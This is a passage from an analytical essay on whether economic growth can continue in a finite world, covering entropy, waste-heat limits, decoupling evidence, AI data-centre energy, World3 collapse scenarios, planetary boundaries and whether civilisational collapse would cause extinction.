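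Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues (2018), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, found that life satisfaction is more than twice as sensitive to a fall in output as to a rise of the same size. Andreessen could cite this for his view that stagnation causes misery. Post-growth researchers reply that a recession in an economy that depends on growth differs from a planned end to growth in one that doesn't. Even if so, people would have to live through the transition before they could benefit from it.

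### What the critics refute

None of the critics shows that people would be better off without modern technology, and most don't try to. The fall in child mortality would outweigh many hours wasted in traffic. A reader who relied on Ellul or Illich to judge the last two centuries as a whole would be misled.

The claim that more technology is always better is much harder to defend, though this depends on what it means. If it means that every new technology improves life, leaded petrol refutes it. It could instead mean that a society with more technical capability can always do at least as well as one with less, because it need not use what it has. But when some people use a technology, they can take away choices from everyone else. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok are a good counterexample, because each of them could stop using it, but stopping alone was worth little to them.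 Illich's pedestrian among the motorways is in the same position.

More output also does not necessarily mean more wellbeing, even if Stevenson and Wolfers are completely right. On a logarithmic curve, the benefit of each extra dollar keeps shrinking as income rises, though it never reaches zero. Growth can therefore reach Daly's economic limit, where its extra costs exceed its extra benefits, while the curve is still rising, so the absence of a satiation point doesn't refute him. The happiness studies don't prove that rich countries have reached this limit either, because that would require measuring the costs in the same units as the benefits.

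Andreessen's last and most important defence is that no material problem exists, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology can't solve. On this view particular inventions may do harm, but people notice, invent something better and come out ahead. The history of CFCs fits this view reasonably well. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and industry produced substitutes. But technology was only part of the solution, since the substitutes spread because a treaty required it, and the treaty rested on the kind of precaution that Andreessen calls "deeply immoral".

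The repair also took time, and people were alive to make it. A society can usually correct mistakes that are slow or local, and nearly all the evidence for techno-optimism comes from mistakes of that sort. An invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct it, and even a slow exhaustion of resources could be irreparable if it destroyed the industries needed to find substitutes. Two centuries of falling mortality are weak evidence about the chance of either.

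## Can growth continue for ever in a finite world?

Critics of growth often argue that nothing on Earth can grow for ever because the Earth is finite, and they treat this argument as unanswerable. It is correct about throughput, the materials and energy an economy uses, and one can estimate how long growth in throughput could last at a given rate. It is much less clear that the argument applies to the value of output. Extinction does not follow directly in either case, because growth can stop without anybody dying.

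### The entropy law

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who taught Herman Daly, made the classic physical case against endless growth in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). The second law of thermodynamics holds that entropy never falls in an isolated system. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out into forms that can no longer do work. A lump of coal can drive an engine only once. Afterwards all its energy still exists, but in slightly warmer air that cannot drive an engine.

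Georgescu-Roegen pointed out that coal and ore enter the economy in a concentrated, useful form and leave it as waste. Economics textbooks omit this when they show money circling between firms and households as if the economy could run on its own. He concluded that each generation's use of minerals leaves less for the next, and that even Daly's steady state would only postpone the end. In 1975 he suggested that humanity's destiny might be "a short, but fiery, exciting and extravagant life", and that amoebas could inherit the planet afterwards.

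But the Earth is not an isolated system. It absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space as infrared, which carries entropy away. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. Living things have used sunlight to build ordered structures for more than three billion years. So the entropy law does not rule out an economy that lasts as long as the sun shines.

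Georgescu-Roegen distinguished stocks such as coal, which people can burn as fast as they like, from the flow of sunlight, which arrives at a rate they cannot change. He also argued that the Earth receives almost no new matter, so wear and corrosion would eventually scatter its useful metals beyond recovery. Physicists have generally rejected this as a law of nature, because anyone with enough energy can gather scattered atoms again. In theory, separating a kilogram of copper from a mixture in which one atom in a billion is copper takes less than a megajoule of work, far less than producers now use to extract it from ore. But someone would have to process a huge amount of material. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, thinks recovering the scarce elements in electronics takes an enormous amount of energy, but accepts that extreme technology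 could turn every shortage of materials into a shortage of energy.

The entropy argument supports only a limit on how fast people can use energy and materials. That limit could be very high, since the Earth absorbs 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use.

### Waste heat

Steady growth would use up a factor of 6,000 quickly. If energy use starts at E₀ and grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches a level E after ln(E/E₀) / ln(1 + g) years. Growing at 2.3% a year from 20 terawatts, human energy use would take about 380 years to equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At 30% a year, it would take about 33 years. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work first. A car's motion becomes heat in its brakes and tyres, and a computer's electricity becomes heat in the room.

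Tom Murphy made this calculation famous. According to UC San Diego, where he taught, he started from 18 terawatts and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. On Do the Math, he called the assumptions behind his analysis "deeply flawed" and said that this was the point. He wanted to show that a growth rate people regard as normal leads to an absurd result within a few centuries, not to make a forecast.

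This warming comes from waste heat rather than greenhouse gases, so clean energy would not prevent it. A fusion reactor releases as much heat as a coal plant of the same thermal power. But waste heat is a minor problem at present. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

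Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on other planets, treat the Earth as a single surface that must radiate as much heat as it receives. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if waste heat equals a fraction q of the absorbed sunlight, a surface that starts at 288 kelvin (15 °C) warms by 288 × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1] degrees. They take their thresholds for serious damage from earlier studies in ecology and climate science. Their formula, applied to today's 20 terawatts, gives the following dates.

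| Warming from waste heat | What may happen | Energy use needed | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses worldwide | 10,000 TW | 630 | 275 | 24 |
| 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for humans and most other mammals | 21,000 TW | 700 | 305 | 27 |
| 42 °C | The planet begins to lose its water | 87,000 TW | 840 | 370 | 32 |
| 54 °C | Human energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 120,000 TW | 870 | 380 | 33 |

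The model is crude and leaves out the changes in clouds, ice and vegetation that would follow such warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, the model gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave about 0.5 °C. But the dates depend on the logarithm of the energy limit, so even large errors in the limit change them only moderately.

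Their own paper illustrates this. They calculate the highest power that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet could reach, and their result corresponds to between 300 and 1,000 terawatts. This can't be right, because 1,000 terawatts would add only 2 watts per square metre, less than greenhouse gases already add. Their formula, with standard values for the range of sunlight in which a planet keeps liquid water, gives more than 400,000 terawatts, so they seem to have made an error in the units. They also conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year has less than 1,000 years from the start of its industrial growth. With the corrected limit, it has about 1,350. An error of more than a thousandfold in the limit therefore changes the date by seven centuries at 1% growth, and by about three centuries at 2.3%.

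The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote in 1969 that human heat would rival the sun's in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the rate he saw, which was about 5% a year. Growth has since slowed to about 2%, which makes the projected date centuries later.

### Sunlight, efficiency and space

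Solar power would reduce the heating somewhat. Most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as a fusion plant supplying the same energy. At 2.3% growth, that postpones each date in the table by about 53 years. But the supply of sunlight is limited too. Murphy calculated that panels covering all the world's land at 20% efficiency would yield about 7,000 terawatts. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year from today's level would exceed that in less than 260 years.

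Engineers could also shade the Earth, with particles in the air or screens in space, to offset the warming from more waste heat. Balbi and Lingam mention this possibility but note that it could leave less sunlight for solar panels.

Efficiency lets people get more from the same energy, but only up to a point, since no motor can turn more than 100% of its energy into work. If every machine in the world needed half as much energy, growth at 2.3% a year would cancel the saving in 30 years. It would cancel a tenfold cut in a century.

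People could use energy in space without heating the Earth, but a second Earth, ready to use, would allow only 30 more years of growth at 2.3% a year, and the next doubling would need two more Earths. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that a chemical rocket would take about as long to reach a neighbouring star. Murphy calculates that, at that rate of growth, energy use would equal the sun's total output in about 1,300 years.

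Faster spacecraft wouldn't solve the problem. Settlers who spread out in all directions at a constant speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. After t years, this volume grows by a fraction 3/t per year, whatever the speed. That is 3% after a century but only 0.3% after a thousand years, so growth at any constant percentage would eventually exceed it.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takes the same reasoning further by counting atoms. He supposes that the world economy grows at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, which would make it about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. If the economy doubled every year instead, it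 would reach this point in about 250 years.

Some readers answered that they could worry about this in a few thousand years. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. On that scale, a few centuries of steady growth are very unusual, and he thinks people should expect the growth to end in stagnation, in an even faster boom that soon reaches its limits, or in collapse. This is a good reason not to take steady growth for granted, but the calculation itself doesn't make any of these endings likely this century.

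### Can value keep growing on its own?

The supply of energy and atoms limits how much material and energy an economy can use, but Karnofsky's 2% growth rate refers to the value of output. A new novel need not use more paper than an old one. Karnofsky acknowledges in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that many readers objected on these grounds, asking why creativity couldn't keep making life better with the same materials.

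The number of atoms doesn't settle whether growth can continue, because the value of things depends on how people arrange the atoms. Just 235 atoms that can each be in one of two states have more than 3 × 10⁷⁰ possible arrangements. The number of possible novels or medicines is vastly larger, and people won't run out of them in 8,200 years. But people would also have to value the new things that much more than the old ones, and Karnofsky's scepticism about this is reasonable. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years is 234 doublings. If each doubling of income raised life satisfaction by a quarter of a standard deviation, as Stevenson and Wolfers' data suggest for the incomes they studied, and population stayed the same, the average person would end up nearly 60 standard deviations more satisfied than people are now. It is hard to know what that would mean. The argument supports little more than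 Karnofsky's own conclusion, which is that such an economy is imaginable but he wouldn't bet on it.

Murphy makes a more economic objection in a second post, which Resilience republished as *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011). The forum thread *Well, that about wraps it up for growth* (2011) quotes its central claim that as long as activities with physical limits make up a finite part of the economy, better gadgets can't keep the economy growing indefinitely. For growth to continue, people would eventually have to do almost nothing but provide services for each other. One commenter in the thread didn't see why that would be a problem.

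The objection holds if we add up output at fixed prices, but national statisticians measure long-run growth by averaging the growth rates of the parts of the economy, weighting each by its current share of spending. Suppose food, energy and materials stay at 20% of spending and their quantity never increases, while everything else improves by 2% a year. The economy then grows by 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% a year for as long as the improvement lasts. Food, energy and materials keep their share because their prices rise relative to other prices, as the price of haircuts has. To rule out endless growth in output, Murphy would have to show that the rest of the economy must also stop improving.

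He may well be right, since services need computers, buildings and people who eat. People also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. These are reasons to expect growth in value to slow at some point, but they don't yield a formula that predicts when.

### How much decoupling has happened?

For the next few decades, whether output has begun to grow without a rise in throughput matters more than whether it could in principle. Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020) examined 835 studies in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions*. They found that relative decoupling, in which throughput grows more slowly than output, is common for materials and carbon dioxide. Absolute decoupling, in which throughput falls while output grows, was rare over long periods, although some rich countries had recently achieved it for carbon dioxide.

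Their finding on energy matters more for the heat argument. Economies have reduced the primary energy (the energy in the fuel they start from) needed per unit of output, largely by wasting less of it on the way to the user. The useful work and heat that reached people showed little sign of decoupling from output. If that pattern holds, much of the past progress came from reducing waste, which will yield less and less as machines approach their maximum efficiency.

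Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel's *Is green growth happening?* (2023) covers only carbon dioxide. It counts the emissions from making a country's imports as well as those within its borders, so a country cannot improve its record by moving its factories abroad. Between 2013 and 2019, 11 rich countries cut these emissions while their economies grew. At that pace, they would need an average of more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%. Vogel and Hickel conclude that this is far too slow to meet the Paris climate targets fairly. They define a fair share by dividing the remaining carbon budget equally by population, which is open to dispute, but 220 years would be too slow on almost any definition.

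The study also shows that an economy can grow while its emissions fall, which some critics used to deny. But falling emissions are a poor guide to the ultimate limit on growth, because a country that replaces coal with nuclear power has decoupled its output from carbon dioxide but may still produce as much heat as before.

According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025*, world energy demand rose by 2.2% in 2024 while output rose by 3.2%, a relative decoupling of about 1% a year. Material extraction has also grown more slowly than output. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reports that extraction rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to over 100 billion, while world output grew roughly fivefold. Some countries have done better. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its output has grown by more than half,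 and Britain's energy use has fallen by more than a quarter over much the same period. This is partly because both countries now import more goods that other countries use energy to make.

For world output to grow by 3% a year with no increase in energy use, the energy needed per unit of output would have to fall by about 3% a year, three times as fast as in 2024. After 400 years, a dollar's worth of output would need less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy it needs now. Pueyo accepts that GDP could keep rising through things like online services, but adds that greater efficiency often makes energy-intensive products cheaper, so people buy more of them and some or all of the energy saving is lost. Economists call this the rebound effect. On the evidence so far, decoupling slows the growth of throughput. Some countries have stopped that growth for a time, but the world as a whole has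 not.

### The end of the world on a Friday

In 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They wrote that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

In most species, crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. The best fit was N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the year, and it was typically within about 7% of the estimates. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so the population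 would double infinitely many times before the end of 2026.

Demographers called the paper ridiculous, but for three decades its curve predicted world population better than their projections did. Javier Birchenall, an economist quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), says that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the curve outperformed them. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in 1987 called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the real population fell behind the curve only around 1993. When the world reached 8 billion people in November 2022, the curve gave about 45 billion.

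By then the cause of the growth had long since changed. In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears says that the population boom came from falling death rates, especially among children, rather than from more births. Death rates can't keep falling at the same speed for ever. Meanwhile, parents began to have fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists family planning, women's education, contraception, city life and the survival of more children among the reasons. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and then fell because people made different choices, not because of famine or overcrowding.

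Von Foerster was at least partly joking. The date was his birthday, and the paper ended by recommending smaller families. He had shown only that growth along this curve could not continue, since an infinite population is impossible. The fitted curve gave no information about whether mass death or smaller families would end that growth.

Murphy's calculation has the same logic, and he interprets it correctly. American energy use grew at 2.9% a year for more than three centuries, then almost stopped growing while the planet's heat limit was still thousands of terawatts away. Techno-optimists should interpret their own growth curves just as carefully. Karnofsky cites a model by David Roodman, based on past economic growth, that also reaches infinity this century. He takes this as a sign that growth may speed up until it meets its limits, but growth could equally slow down first, as population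 growth did.

So growth in throughput has to end, and growth at anything like the historical rate can last some centuries at most on Earth. Physics alone doesn't set a near date or imply a catastrophe. The calculated dates assume a growth rate that people may not maintain. In Balbi and Lingam's worst outcome, a civilisation raises its energy use until it goes extinct, but it would have to keep building power stations while the heat killed its members. They list two other outcomes, an end to growth and a move into space, and allow that a collapse short of extinction might bring energy use back down. Other limits, such as the proposed planetary boundaries or those in World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, could matter much sooner than waste heat, but the case for them depends on evidence about particular resources and ecosystems.

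### AI's electricity

AI has renewed interest in energy limits because data centres use so much electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projects about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, which implies growth of roughly 15% a year and about 550 terawatt-hours in 2026. The share is larger in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 4.4% in 2023 and expected it to be between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

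Power is a constraint for the companies involved. The agency warned that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in a rich country, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. But these are shortages of equipment and permits, which companies can eventually overcome.

Data centres use very little energy compared with the planet's limits. The 415 terawatt-hours they used in 2024 is an average of 0.047 terawatts, about a quarter of 1% of human energy use. If their use kept growing at 15% a year, in about 44 years it would match all of humanity's current use, and in a little over a century it would match the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun. This calculation assumes a constant growth rate, but growth rates can change, as population growth did after von Foerster calculated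 that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

AI could matter much more through its effect on the rest of the economy. Some economists think that automating most work could raise growth to 20% or 30% a year. Whether this would bring the physical limits nearer depends on how much of the growth needs energy. An AI boom that mostly produced software and drug designs might need little extra energy, while one that built huge numbers of robots and factories would need a great deal. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, waste heat could warm the planet by 6 °C in 24 years. But the world would have to add 6 terawatts in the first year alone, about as much as it used in total in the late 1960s. If energy use grew by only 3% a year while output grew by 30%, the same warming would take more than 200 years. Pueyo expects superintelligence to loosen the limits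 on growth at first, by finding ways around scarce resources, but adds that faster growth could soon use up this advantage.

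## Would growth end in collapse, and could a collapse kill everyone?

At historical growth rates, waste heat would take centuries to make the Earth uninhabitable. In the most famous warning about growth, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), an MIT team under Dennis Meadows wrote that if current trends continued, the world would reach its limits much sooner, within a hundred years. The most probable result, they wrote, would be a sudden fall in both population and industrial capacity. To argue that such a collapse would lead to extinction, a critic has to show that the survivors would die too.

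### How World3 works

Meadows's team used a computer model called World3. It treats the world as a single region and follows about 150 variables from 1900 to 2100, calculating each step from the one before. The variables belong to five groups: population, industrial capital such as factories and machines, food, non-renewable resources, and persistent pollution, meaning long-lasting substances that build up in the environment.

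Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. People have children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories. Other factors hold growth back. Farmland is finite, mining needs more machinery as the best ores run out, and pollution shortens lives and makes land less fertile.

In the standard run, or "business as usual", past trends continue. Industry grows until mining takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output falls. Modern farms need fertiliser and machines, so food output falls as well, and health services shrink at the same time. The death rate rises and the population drops.

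A limit alone need not cause a collapse. If people noticed it and reacted at once, growth would level off just below it. In the World3 model they react late because, by default, pollution takes 20 years to do its harm and people take another 20 years to adjust to a change in life expectancy. Suppose emissions grow by 3% a year and pass the safe level today, but nobody sees the damage for 20 years. By then emissions are 1.03²⁰, or 1.8 times, the safe level, and the pollution from those 20 years has yet to do its harm.

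Ecologists use a simple equation to model how a population can overshoot its limit. If a population N grows at a rate r towards a limit K, but responds to its own size only after a delay of τ years, then: dN/dt = rN(t) × [1 − N(t − τ)/K]. The population overshoots the limit when r × τ is greater than about 0.37. At 3% annual growth, this happens if the delay is longer than about 12 years. At an explosive 30%, it happens if the delay is longer than about 15 months.

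In this equation, a population that overshoots swings back towards the same limit. In World3, the population collapses because overshoot also lowers the limit. Hungry people overwork the soil, and accumulated pollution keeps poisoning it, so land that could once have fed a smaller population no longer can.

### More resources and better technology

One objection is that the world may contain more resources than the MIT team assumed, which was enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But if use grows at a rate g, a stock that would last S years at today's rate lasts only ln(1 + gS)/g years. At 3% growth, a 250-year supply lasts 71 years, and doubling it to a 500-year supply adds only 21 years, for a total of 92.

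When the team doubled the initial stock of resources in World3, industry grew for longer and emitted more pollution, which then cut food production and raised the death rate. The collapse followed much the same curve but had a different cause. The team then added better technology, and finally changes in what people wanted. Later researchers usually compare these four scenarios.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens |
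|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Past trends and the original resource stock | Scarce resources drain capital from industry, and food and population fall |
| Business as usual 2 (BAU2) | Twice the resources | Pollution causes the collapse |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | Resource efficiency beyond anything in history, much less pollution and much higher crop yields | The cost of all this technology eventually causes a decline |
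| Stabilised world (SW) | Similar technology, smaller families and a ceiling on industrial output per person | Population and output level off without a collapse |

In the 1992 edition, *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows and his co-authors set the ceiling in the last scenario at $350 per person per year and said this would give everyone the comforts of Europe in 1990. The economist William Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, pointed out that income per person in rich countries was then about $20,000, 58 times as much. Meadows told him that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11. The mistake changes how attractive the alternative to collapse looks, but not whether the model collapses.

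### Fifty years of data

In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, checked the 1972 scenarios against 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. He reached the same conclusion in 2012.

Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3, comparing the four scenarios in the table with data on ten variables. She published the results in a journal in 2021 as Gaya Herrington, and most people know the study by that name. BAU2 and CT fit the data most closely and SW least closely, although she had expected BAU to fit best.

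She found that the data lay close to all four scenarios and called this a testament to World3's accuracy. The result is weaker evidence than that suggests, because for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. A world heading for any of them would have produced similar data up to 2019, and a model with no limits might have fitted those years just as well. As with von Foerster's population curve, a good fit to past growth doesn't show how the growth will end.

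In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters so that the model better fitted data from the last 50 years (30 for education). The data covered population, industrial production, food, carbon dioxide in the air, fossil fuel use, education, human development and ecological footprint. The average error was 18% lower than in BAU. In the new run, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and a collapse follows between 2024 and 2030, again because resources run short. Food peaks a few years later than in BAU, and pollution about 50 years later, towards the end of the century.

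The smaller error is weak evidence for those dates. With 35 parameters to adjust, a computer can nearly always reduce the error. The fit also became worse for food, resources and human welfare. One fitted value puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, and the delay before pollution does harm grew from 20 years to more than 110.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the size of the resource stock, which determines when the collapse comes. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in, but how fast people burn coal is weak evidence of how much is left. When they started the computer's search from a larger stock, the search ended at a larger stock. They warn against relying on the timing of the peaks, and add that the model's equations may no longer hold once a collapse begins.

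### Have the peaks arrived?

Neither industrial nor food production had peaked by the end of 2025, the last year with annual totals, although the window Nebel and colleagues gave runs until 2030. CPB, a Dutch government research bureau, recorded growth in world industrial production in both 2024 and 2025. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's cereal harvest passed 3 billion tonnes for the first time in 2025, about 5% more than the year before.

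They did point to some early signs of decline. The human development index started to fall in 2019, the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and education started to decline in 2021. These dates fit the pandemic much better than a resource shortage. Human development and life expectancy have since risen above their 2019 levels.

Older versions of the model can be checked against more years of data. According to Nordhaus, food per person in the 1992 baseline peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades. The actual food supply rose from about 2,700 kilocalories per person per day in the mid-1990s to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 in the same baseline, but manufacturing output per person grew by about 16% between 2015 and 2023, according to UN figures.

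*The Limits to Growth* says that its scenarios are not predictions, and defenders of its World3 model add that the pattern matters more than the date. This is a fair reply to critics who mock the book for being a few years off. But a warning that growth will end in collapse at some unknown time gives people little reason to act now, and much of the book's force came from its claim that time was short. If the predicted date can always be moved back a few years, the forecast also becomes impossible to refute.

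### Prices and substitutes

Economists had attacked the method from the start. In *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), Nordhaus complained that the model's equations came from its builder's intuition instead of data, and that it left out technological progress and a price system. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners look for more, scrap dealers recycle it and manufacturers switch to aluminium or glass fibre. World3 has no prices, so nothing in it responds in quite this way.

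Nordhaus was criticizing World2, an earlier and simpler model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester. Forrester and his colleagues Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had tested single relationships in isolation, such as the one between income and births, although births in the model also depend on food, crowding and pollution. A later defender, writing on Resilience, says that economists expect smooth, gradual change and so miss how real systems crash.

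In *Thinking about the Future* (1973), H. S. D. Cole and other researchers at the University of Sussex applied similar criticisms to World3 itself. They found that the collapse was postponed indefinitely if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control kept improving by a percentage each year. A few years later, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* called the Sussex book excellent and said that Meadows's team had been wrong about resource data and "strikingly oblivious to known technological possibilities".

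Meadows's team replied that Cole and his colleagues had assumed their conclusion, since technology that improves exponentially for ever, at no cost and without delay, will outpace any problem that grows more slowly. Both sides had a point. If output grows at 3% a year and the resources needed per unit of output fall by 2% a year, the 250-year stock lasts about 125 years instead of 71. If the resources needed per unit fall by more than about 3.4% a year, total use shrinks fast enough for the stock never to run out. Whether it runs out therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points in the rate of improvement, and on how long the improvement can continue.

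Nordhaus made the economists' case more exact in 1992. He modelled output as technology multiplied by labour, resources, land and capital, each raised to a power equal to its share of income (0.6 for labour, 0.1 for resources, 0.1 for land and 0.2 for capital). If land is fixed and capital grows in step with output, income per person grows by (h − 0.2n − 0.1u) / 0.8 per cent a year, where h, n and u are the yearly percentage rates of technological improvement, population growth and decline in resource use. If population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 1% a year, technology needs to improve by only 0.3% a year to keep income per person from falling.

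This depends heavily on the 0.1 share for resources. Nordhaus notes that if other inputs are poor substitutes for the scarcest one, its share rises over time and eventually approaches 1. Output would then shrink almost as fast as resource use unless technology made up the difference. So the economists' optimism depends on substitution remaining fairly easy, as it has been for metals. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would become cheaper over ten years, and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell. But one decade of metal prices is a small sample, and nobody has found a substitute for phosphorus in crops.

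Prices also do little to limit pollution, because polluters usually don't pay for it. Nordhaus accepts this and writes that economists can't promise that markets will solve environmental problems. He says growth could still reach a limit if dealing with waste became enormously expensive, or if governments lacked the will to act even though action was cheap. His objections work much better against BAU, in which resources run out, than against BAU2.

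### Planetary boundaries

Many scientists who worry about the kind of danger in BAU2 now use the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. It sets nine boundaries, each for a natural process that keeps conditions on Earth stable. The Planetary Health Check (2026), which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published on September 21, counts seven of the nine as crossed. DW reports that the count was three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023.

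Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists the seven that have been crossed. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to living nature, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals. Land use, freshwater and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and, for the world as a whole, particles in the air are still within safe limits.

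Crossing a boundary means that the risk of serious damage is rising, but the damage may not have happened yet and may still be avoidable. Past a tipping point, by contrast, a change reinforces itself, as when melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* puts the boundary for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, the high-risk line at 450, and the level in the air at 423. Researchers set boundaries cautiously so that people get a warning before a tipping point.

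The count of seven crossed boundaries is less informative than the measurements behind it. The oceans narrowly crossed theirs in 2025, becoming the seventh, partly because researchers had raised the boundary after revising their estimate of the pre-industrial ocean. The boundary for novel entities is zero chemicals released without adequate testing, and any large chemical industry would cross it. Fertiliser is a much clearer case. Farmers and industry fix about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year for agriculture, more than twice the boundary of 62 million, and much of the excess ends up in rivers and coastal waters.

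The framework uses as its baseline the Holocene, the stable period of nearly 12,000 years in which people developed farming and cities. Our species is about 300,000 years old and lived through ice ages before then. There were at most a few million people at the time, and they hunted and gathered, so their survival doesn't mean that eight billion people who depend on farms would be safe outside Holocene conditions. But it does show that the species can survive conditions that are bad for civilisation.

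### How many would have to die

World3 doesn't project human extinction. In the 1992 baseline, the population falls by more than half by 2100, which would still leave billions of people. The decline also partly eases the pressures that caused it, since fewer people need less food and emit less pollution. Extinction would require a cause of death that persists after most people have died.

In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez used three hypothetical catastrophes to examine whether a collapse would directly lead to extinction. In the mildest, half the world's people die but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. In the next, 90% die, infrastructure is heavily damaged and the climate changes severely, as after a nuclear war. In the worst, 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people. She judged extinction within a generation to be exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very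 unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third.

She argues that the survivors would inherit food, tools, seeds and fuel meant for many more people, which would give them time to learn to farm or fish. They would also live in many separate places. If 80 groups survived and each independently had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. One successful group could be enough, since a population needs perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people to avoid dangerous inbreeding.

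This calculation is weak because it assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. The same cold, disease or poison could reach every group, and then the number of groups would matter much less. If there is a 5% chance of a common cause that kills all of them, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez's argument works well for hunger and disorder, which differ from place to place, but less well for something like a long worldwide winter.

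History supports her up to a point. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in a few years without ending European civilisation. After 1492, disease and conquest killed perhaps 90% of the people in the Americas over a century or more, but some survived. No catastrophe of this kind has hit the entire world at once, though, so the probability of the worst case can't be reliably estimated from history.

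### Whether survivors would rebuild

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that survivors would probably also recover. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with domesticated crops, libraries and the metal in ruined cities. Haydn Belfield brings together research on past collapses and existential risk in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). He also concludes that a global collapse would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction and that recovery is likely.

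A permanent failure to recover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died. The exhaustion argument again has some force here, because the first industrial revolution ran on coal near the surface, and people have burned much of it. A second one might have to begin with charcoal, waterwheels and whatever machines survivors could repair. That would probably slow recovery without causing extinction.

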